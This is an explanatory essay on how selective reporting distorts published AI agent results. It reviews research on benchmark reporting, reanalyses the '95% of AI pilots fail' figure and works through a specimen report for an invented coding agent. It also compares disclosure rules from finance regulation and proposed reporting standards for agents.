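Agent papers seldom report the information these methods need. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,289 studies of systems that choose which part of a model, which model or which agent handles a task. The studies used such different benchmarks, measures and baselines that the reviewers couldn't combine effect sizes or draw a funnel plot. Only 25% of the empirical papers reported how much results varied between random seeds. Among the comparisons involving teams of agents, 48% had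 a high risk of bias, compared with 38% overall.

Only 47 of the 80 studies examined in *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reported explicit trading costs, so the returns in trading papers are harder to compare than they look.

### What researchers have measured for agents

No study since 2025 appears to have estimated how many agent results go unpublished, or how much including them would lower the published average. Several studies come close to doing so, and not all of them find a problem.

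The private variants that Singh and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena are direct evidence of selection by companies, but those variants weren't agents. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested whether models look more capable on benchmarks that leading companies publicize than on other benchmarks. It found no statistically significant evidence that companies were tuning their models to the publicized benchmarks or choosing flattering ones to report. The test compares benchmarks with each other, so it could miss a company that runs many configurations and publishes the best one on every benchmark.

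*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) checked 1,122 published comparisons for selective reporting of computing costs. Papers in which the AI method won were no more likely to include cost figures than the rest (p = 0.81). This is mildly reassuring about selective reporting within papers, but the check can't detect results that were never written up.

Mai and colleagues report that their main conclusions held when they kept only studies from named journals and conferences. Their comparison of those studies with preprints can show whether reviewers favor positive results, but neither group includes projects abandoned before anyone wrote a preprint.

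Medical researchers register many clinical trials before they know the results, which helps others detect results that were never published. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes comparing the share of positive results in journals with the share in trial registries. Agent research has no comparable registry.

Outsiders also rarely repeat a test. In 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs covered by *Evaluation Cards* (2026), only one party had reported a result. Reporting by the developer alone was more common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%). Only eight of 40 technical reports on open-weight models in *The novelty exposed* (2026) included any third-party evaluation.

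### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

Selection and careless counting can also make AI look worse. In August 2025, the Fortune article *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025) reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), but the chart in that report shows something different.

| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented | Implemented, as a share of piloted |
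|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom or task-specific AI tools | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |

The first three columns are percentages of all organizations. As Wiblin (2026) points out, 80% of them had never piloted a custom tool, so most of the 95% had not run a pilot at all. A quarter of the organizations that had run one succeeded.

Journalists repeated a mistake made by Challapally and colleagues, who refer to a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions" and write elsewhere that 95% of organizations were getting "zero return". Their chart, however, shows that 40% of organizations had successfully implemented chatbots.

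The 25% figure is also very uncertain. If the chart is based on the 52 organizations the researchers interviewed, about ten had piloted a custom tool and about three had succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for three out of ten is 7% to 65%. Challapally and colleagues also write that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and internally built tools about 33%. Any weighted average of those two rates is above 25%, so either "deployment" was an easier standard than "successful implementation" or the figures are inconsistent.

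A tool counted as successful if users or executives had remarked on its "marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L impact" (P&L is profit and loss). Wiblin calls this an extremely high bar and says companies had six months to meet it. The definition sets no deadline, though, and people's impressions can be generous as well as harsh. BigDATAwire more fairly objects that pilots with some benefit but no sustained profit gain counted as failures. Pilots still in progress would also have counted against the technology, much as open pull requests can lower a coding agent's merge rate.

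The researchers had an interest in the outcome. They recommended AI agents that learn and remember, and named NANDA, their own project, as part of the solution. According to Wiblin, all four researchers were developing or selling such agents. The pilots also included tools such as call summarizers, so even a correct failure rate wouldn't have shown how often agents fail.

### Other ways to underrate agents

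Spectacular failures attract more attention than routine successes. Suppose an agent completes 100,000 tasks and makes a serious mistake on 100 of them. If users post about one mistake in five but only one success in 10,000, readers will see 20 failures and about 10 successes. Two-thirds of the posts will describe failures, even though the agent succeeds on 99.9% of tasks. The posts still show what can go wrong, and a 0.1% failure rate may be far too high if the mistakes do a lot of damage.

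A weak setup can also hide what a model can do. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified that were about ten points apart. The testers had used different scaffolds, and the reports didn't give enough detail to tell which score to trust. On a disclosure scale from 0 to 1, the eight agent papers in the audit averaged 0.38, and none gave the cost of running the models. One person did the scoring, so these figures are approximate.

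Weak setups are a particular risk for baseline agents, because developers have good reason to tune their own agent carefully and little reason to do the same for a competitor's. A single paper can therefore overstate the new agent's performance and understate the old one's. Copying comparison scores from other reports can also distort results, because the testing conditions may have been different. In *The novelty exposed*, 22 of the 40 model reports copied some or all of their comparison scores.

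People who benefit most from an agent may also drop out of a study, as happened when developers in METR's second productivity trial held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

Many published failures involve models that hardly anyone still uses. Mai and colleagues note that peer review often takes 6 to 18 months. If agents' failure rate on some job halves every nine months, a result that takes 18 months to appear will show four times the current failure rate. An old failure is more informative when a better model wouldn't have fixed the cause. For example, the 2.3% fee on every trade in DX Terminal Pro would drain a newer agent's account just as quickly if the agent traded as often.

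## Report an agent's performance so that others can check it

Most corrections for selection need records that only the agent's developer has, so the developer has to decide what to record before the test begins.

### Before the test

Suppose a company wants to show how well Fettle, an invented coding agent, fixes bugs. It starts by writing down what it will claim and how it will measure that.

| Decision | Fettle's plan |
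|---|---|
| Claim | Fettle fixes more bugs than the company's previous agent |
| Population | Bugs reported to 12 open-source Python projects in October 2026 |
| Success rule | The tests pass, and a maintainer who doesn't know which agent wrote the fix would accept it; crashes and timeouts count as failures |
| Benchmark | The previous agent, on the same bugs |
| Period and stopping rule | October 5 to 30, one attempt at each of 60 randomly drawn bugs, with no early stop |
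| Permitted tuning | None after October 4; three fixed configurations get 20 bugs each, at random |

For trading agents, Xu and colleagues would also fix the capital, the investment horizon and the list of assets. The developer can then make claims only about the listed assets. A test on five stocks chosen in advance, for example, doesn't show how the agent would perform on stocks in general.

The stopping rule prevents the common error of testing repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result. If a developer does this with two equally good agents, checking for a difference at the 5% level after 20, 40 and 60 runs, the chance of a false positive is about 11% instead of 5%.

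Next, the company registers the plan by recording its text and date so that nobody can change them later. The easiest way is to post the plan in a public registry. If the plan contains secrets, the company can instead post a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text. Changing one character of the plan would change the hash, so when the company releases the plan, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that the text is the original.

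If plans are secret, however, a developer could register 20 of them, each with a different claim, and reveal only the one that came true. A registry can prevent this by numbering each developer's plans and publishing all of them after a fixed delay. It also has to verify who is registering, or a developer could spread the 20 plans over 20 accounts.

Registration works best when the outcomes haven't happened yet, like next month's bugs or share prices. It is much less useful for a backtest, because the prices already exist and the developer may have run the test before registering it. The company can still change a registered plan if something goes wrong, as long as it dates the change and gives the reason.

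### During the test

The software that runs the agent should write the log, as Gencay's backtesting function did, because people tend to forget the trials that failed. Each entry needs the configuration, the start and end times, the outcome, the cost and any help from a person. A restart gets its own entry and does not overwrite the original. A crash also needs an entry, but it is easy to miss if the error stops the program before the logging step.

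The entry should also identify exactly what ran. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that providers can switch the model behind a name without notice, so two papers that report results for "gpt-4o" several months apart may have tested different models. A run date helps readers work out which model was tested. The test environment can also change. Developers often package it as a container image, and a label such as "latest" can later refer to different software. A digest, which is a hash of the image's contents, always refers to the same software. None of the eight agent benchmark papers in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit gave a digest.

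Trading agents that learn as they trade need dated versions of their prompts and memory. Xu and colleagues note that if an agent revised its prompt in June, nobody can replay the new prompt on March's prices as though it had existed then.

The software can make deletions visible by including the hash of the previous log entry in each new one. Removing or editing an old entry then breaks the chain from that point on. The company could still rebuild the whole chain, so it should publish the latest hash every day. The chain protects only what was logged, so a developer who started logging after a month of experiments can't recover that month's records and should disclose the gap.

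### After the test

The report should account for every run and explain why runs failed. AgentBench, the highest-scoring agent benchmark in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit, is a good example. It reports how often agents ran out of context, gave an answer in the wrong format, attempted an invalid action or reached the turn limit.

The report also needs a measure of spread and a statement of what varied. A trading agent's returns can vary from day to day, between stocks and between complete reruns, and these are separate quantities. Xu and colleagues give the example of FinBen, a finance benchmark that reports 95% confidence intervals around a 28.19% return and a Sharpe ratio of 1.51 for GPT-4. It isn't clear whether those intervals describe variation between stocks or between runs.

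Xu and colleagues recommend calculating the effect of costs in two ways. The first is to deduct fees from a fixed list of trades, which shows how much the fees reduce the gross return. The second is to rerun the agent with fees included, because an agent with less cash may trade differently.

Finally, somebody other than the developer should check the result. The easiest check is to recalculate the score from the published log, which catches arithmetic errors and logged runs that were left out of the score. Running the agent again on the same tasks also tests whether the log is believable. Testing it on new tasks is better, because the developer can't have tuned the agent to them.

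### A specimen report

The company had tried 40 configurations on 50 development tasks before it registered the plan, and chose the three with the highest scores. This is its report after the live test.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Configurations tried | 40, each on the same 50 development tasks |
| Configurations chosen | 3, with development scores of 66%, 62% and 62% |
| Live runs | 60 started: 30 succeeded, 21 failed, 9 crashed |
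| Success rate | 50% (95% interval 38% to 62%) |
| Successes by configuration | 13, 10 and 7 out of 20 |
| Previous agent | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Fettle's lead | 10 points (95% interval −6 to +26) |
| Human help | An engineer answered a question in 3 runs, 2 of which succeeded |
| Cost of Fettle's model calls | $6,000 for development, $300 for the live runs |
| Exclusions | None; 3 of the 9 crashes came from an outage at the model provider |
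| Changes to the plan | None |

The same data could support several very different headlines.

| Headline | Calculation | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| "Fettle fixes 59% of bugs" | 30 of 51 | The nine crashed runs |
| "Fettle fixed 30 of 60 bugs (50%, 95% interval 38% to 62%)" | 30 of 60 | No live runs |
| "Fettle fixes 72% of bugs" | 13 of 18 | Two crashes and the other two configurations |
| "Fettle solves 66% of tasks" | 33 of 50 development tasks | 39 configurations and the whole live test |

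Reporting 59% means assuming that the crashed runs would have succeeded as often as the others. A user whose run crashes still has a bug, so 50% is the right figure for the registered claim. The interval includes 59%, so Fettle's true success rate could be that high, but the company can't show that by leaving out nine failures. Excluding only the three crashes from the outage gives 30 of 57, or 53%, which the company can mention as a secondary result. Without human help, the rate was 28 of 60, or 47%.

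The 72% is no better, because if the three configurations were equally good, chance would produce gaps at least as large as those between 13, 10 and 7 successes about one time in six.

Testing 40 configurations mainly affects the development scores. Suppose every configuration had a true success rate of 50%. A score on 50 tasks would then have a standard deviation of about 7 points. The top three of 40 independent scores would average about 1.8 standard deviations above the true rate, or 63%, which matches the average of the development scores of 66%, 62% and 62%. The search may therefore have found nothing better than a typical configuration, and the live result of 50% is consistent with that.

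The 50% itself needs no correction for the 40 configurations, because the company had finished choosing before the first live run and reports all three.

The registered claim remains unproven. Fettle alone fixed 15 of the bugs and the previous agent alone fixed 9, a difference that could easily be luck. If the true lead is 10 percentage points, the company would need to test both agents on about 300 bugs for an 80% chance of detecting it.

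### What finance already requires

Investment firms have a standard that keeps failures in the record. CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) for Firms* (2019) requires a firm to group the accounts that follow one strategy into a composite and report their combined return. When an account closes, its earlier returns stay in the composite's history. The firm can't change a composite's definition retroactively, join real returns to a backtest, or annualize returns for periods shorter than a year. If every account in a composite closes and the firm later restarts the strategy, it must show two separate records with a visible break between them. If an agent's owner followed that rule, they couldn't hide a loss by restarting the agent with fresh money.

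GIPS still leaves room for selection. Firms must include fee-paying accounts in their composites but can leave out accounts that don't pay fees. A firm could therefore test 40 agents with its own money, offer the best three to clients, and leave the other 37 out of its composites. An account also counts only for periods in which the firm managed it from beginning to end. With monthly returns, if an agent loses half of a client's money on the 12th and the client leaves on the 15th, the composite can exclude that loss. A firm must also keep closed composites on its list for five years, but it can remove closed pooled funds immediately.

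The standard binds only investment firms that choose to claim compliance, and they must apply it to the whole firm. Shashoua (2026), in *Global Investment Performance Standards*, reports that more than 1,600 organizations claim compliance, including the 25 largest asset managers. The 2020 edition is the latest comprehensive revision, followed by small changes in 2025. Outside verification is optional. It covers a firm's policies and procedures, and verified firms must print a statement that verification gives no assurance that any particular report is accurate. GIPS does not cover a company that sells a trading agent but manages no money.

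The US Marketing Rule is compulsory, but only for investment advisers that are registered, or required to be registered, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021) describes the rule's conditions. An adviser who advertises the results of similar portfolios may leave some out only if this doesn't make the advertised results materially higher. Except for private funds, the adviser must show returns over one, five and ten years, or over the portfolio's life if it is shorter. An adviser who shows the results of only part of a portfolio must provide, or offer to provide, the results of the whole.

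Backtests are "hypothetical performance" under the rule, according to Troutman's *The SEC's New Marketing Rule, Practically Speaking*. An adviser can advertise them only if it has policies to make sure they are relevant to the audience's finances and goals, and gives that audience enough information to understand the assumptions and risks. These conditions don't expressly require the adviser to disclose how many backtests it ran to get the one it advertises, though that number is clearly relevant to the risks.

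An adviser who wants to use results from a previous firm must establish that the same people or the same algorithm was primarily responsible for them. If a trading agent's underlying language model has changed since then, it is doubtful that the algorithm is still the same.

SEC staff have since issued guidance on narrower points. Thompson Hine's *SEC Updates Marketing Rule FAQs* explains that advisers may now show part of a portfolio's results without deducting fees, under certain conditions. The latest answers, from January 2026, concern model fees and disqualifying orders (Allensworth, Porter and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Staff Issues Two New FAQs on Marketing Rule*). Neither set of answers deals with how many backtests an adviser ran.

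The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, has long required commodity trading advisors and pool operators to print a warning beside hypothetical results, stating that such results have the benefit of hindsight. The warning doesn't include the number of trials, which readers would need to correct for.

None of the three sets of rules covers the makers of coding and research agents. General laws against fraud and deceptive advertising still apply to them, but they don't prescribe which denominator to use.

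### What regulators have punished

In March 2024, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. Neither admitted nor denied the charges, according to Reuters' *US SEC fines two investment advisers over AI claims* (2024). Delphia's share was $225,000, according to PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for ‘AI Washing’ Marketing Violations*. The Global Predictions case is more relevant to track records because, according to Thomson Reuters, the firm couldn't substantiate its performance claims and had shown hypothetical performance on its public website.

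Later that year, the SEC settled with another adviser, its parent company, the parent's chief executive and a board member over claims that AI ran the adviser's automated trading (Seward & Kissel, 2024). The CFTC's largest case of this kind concerned Mirror Trading International, which told investors that a bot was trading currencies for them. In 2023, a US court ordered the company to repay about $1.7 billion.

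The newest cases involve alleged theft. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes an SEC suit accusing two shell entities of taking $12.5 million from more than 300 investors through a fake AI trading platform. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports losses of more than $15 million from fake AI stock-trading schemes.

Most of these cases concern AI, trades or results that didn't exist or that the firm couldn't support. None is known to have involved a true result picked from many. Such selection may soon matter more, since Private Equity Law Report's *Navigating Persistent Challenges and Ambiguities of the Marketing Rule* says most enforcement of the rule has involved hypothetical performance, and a backtest is the easiest kind of result to select. A lack of punishment doesn't show that a claim is sound. The SEC brought only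 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026, continuing a decline, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The agency's enforcement leaders say they don't measure success by the number of cases.

### Standards proposed for agents

Researchers have proposed several ways to report agents' results. A useful way to compare them is by whether each would have revealed Fettle's nine crashes and 40 configurations.

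Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit form has five fields: the benchmark and its version, the scaffold and test environment, the model settings, the cost, and the reasons for failure. A full score means a competent reader could try to repeat the test. The form includes the number of tasks and a count of each type of failure, so it would expose the crashes. It also covers whether a benchmark score comes from one attempt or the best of several. But it has no field for the number of configurations tried, so the other 37 could stay hidden.

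Rollout cards preserve the full record of the runs behind a score, so they would also show the crashes. They would show the other configurations only if the developer published cards for them.

Princeton researchers launched the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in 2025. Its operators run the agents themselves with one shared test program, report cost beside accuracy and release the logs. They would record any crashes in their own test but wouldn't learn how many configurations the company had tried. That matters less when the company doesn't control the test or choose which run to publish.

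The protocol that Xu and colleagues propose for trading agents is the only one of the four that would have developers keep every candidate they evaluated, with dates. Developers would then either correct for the selection or test the selected candidate on data they had held back. The protocol also covers the choice of assets, the model's possible memory of the test period, and costs. A coding agent's developer could use the parts about selection almost unchanged.

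| Proposal | Crashed runs | Configurations tried | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-field audit form | Yes | No | A pilot audit of 12 papers |
| Rollout cards | Yes | Only if the developer publishes them | Software and 21 published examples |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Yes, in its own runs | No | Working leaderboard |
| Protocol for trading claims | Yes | Yes | Proposal |

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is meant for people who build benchmarks, so it wouldn't require either disclosure from Fettle's developer.

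No major journal or leaderboard appears to require the audit form or the trading protocol yet. Moghadasi and Ghaderi aren't sure others will adopt their form, though they note that machine learning conferences eventually adopted a reproducibility checklist. Terminal-Bench requires submitters to provide complete results and logs, which is probably the closest thing to an enforced standard for coding agents.

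Of the 80 trading studies that Xia and colleagues examined, 50 reported splitting their data in time order and 48 reported some control for survivorship bias. But of the 14 studies whose choice of assets Xu and colleagues assessed, none had reconstructed which stocks were available at the time or explained what happened to those that dropped out. The two groups used different samples and also different standards, since a study can mention a control without documenting it well enough to check.

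### Objections to disclosure

Developers often say that full records would reveal trade secrets, and some would, because a competitor could learn from a list of failed prompts what not to try. Publishing a private set of tasks also spoils it for later tests. But a reader doesn't need the prompts to correct for the search, since even the deflated Sharpe ratio uses only summary statistics. For records that have to stay private, Masters and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version that lists what is missing and why. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement could check the rest.

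Cost is a weaker objection, at least to the log itself. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote about 30 lines of code for each of two existing agent programs to make them record their settings after every run, and they put the extra cost per result at roughly zero. They found omissions in the 12 papers but no false statements, which suggests that automatic records would help more than stricter reviewers.

Checking and presenting the results costs more. In 2021, the SEC estimated that the Marketing Rule's performance conditions would take advisers about 1.2 million hours a year, or 92 hours and about $32,000 for each adviser that advertises performance. That is a lot for a two-person company but very little for a large fund. Larger tests also take a lot of work. Running Fettle on 300 bugs would cost only $1,500 at $5 a run, but maintainers would have to judge up to 600 fixes from the two agents.

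Trials outside the log are harder to detect. A developer can experiment on a personal account, delete the results and start the official log with the best configuration. Bills can reveal some of this. Fettle's development runs cost $3 each, so trying one configuration on 50 tasks costs $150. If the provider had billed the company $8,700 for development instead of the $6,000 in the log, the unlogged $2,700 would be enough to pay for 18 more configurations. This check fails when the developer uses several accounts or runs an open-weight model on its own computers. Having someone else test the agent on new tasks is better protection because it doesn't depend on the developer to count every trial honestly.

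Developers can also shrink the denominator by defining an attempt narrowly. If Fettle's developer counted a run only once the agent had proposed a fix, most crashes and timeouts would not count as attempts. The safest definition starts the attempt when somebody assigns the task. GIPS addresses a similar problem by requiring firms to set their rules for including accounts in advance. A broad definition can be unfair to the agent, for example by counting a provider's outage as a failure, so the specimen report lists crashes caused by provider outages separately.

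The most serious objection is that honest developers lose customers. A company that reports 50% looks worse than a rival that omits its crashes and reports 59%, even if the two agents are identical. The history of GIPS suggests that this penalty is real and that buyers can remove it. Sean Gilligan, a GIPS compliance adviser quoted by Shashoua, says traditional fund managers comply because it became the norm. Many managers of alternative investments don't, because large investors avoid requiring it for fear of limiting whom they can hire. He says it is hard to persuade those managers to spend the money "when it's not helping them actually bring in more investors."

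Leaderboards could apply the same pressure without waiting for developers to agree. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest showing what each developer disclosed beside its score. If a rival reported 59% but not how many runs crashed, the leaderboard would show a blank for that number. Buyers can also apply pressure by asking every seller how many runs it started and treating a refusal as a reason to run their own test.

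### A minimum and a full standard

A company that uses an agent's track record to ask the public for money should have an auditor check that record first, but a student with a new coding agent shouldn't need an auditor to post a result.

| | Minimum for a small team | Full standard for public or investment claims |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A dated page with the claim, the success rule and the number of runs | Public registration of the full plan, including the benchmark, stopping rule and permitted tuning |
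| Log | An automatic count of configurations and runs, including crashes | Every trial, restart and human intervention, in a log that an auditor compares with the bills |
| Results | Successes out of all runs started, with an interval | Results for every chosen configuration, spread across reruns, all costs, and corrections for selection |
| Outside check | Published outcomes that anyone can add up | An independent recalculation and a test on new tasks or in a later period |
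| Errors | A dated correction on the same page | A correction sent to everyone who received the original |

The full standard is stricter than GIPS about private trials because an agent's developer can run many of them cheaply. The minimum should add very little work for a team that already saves its results. For Fettle, most of it would fit in two sentences: "We tried 40 configurations on 50 practice tasks and ran the best three on 60 new bugs. They fixed 30 (50%, 95% interval 38% to 62%), and we counted the nine crashes as failures."
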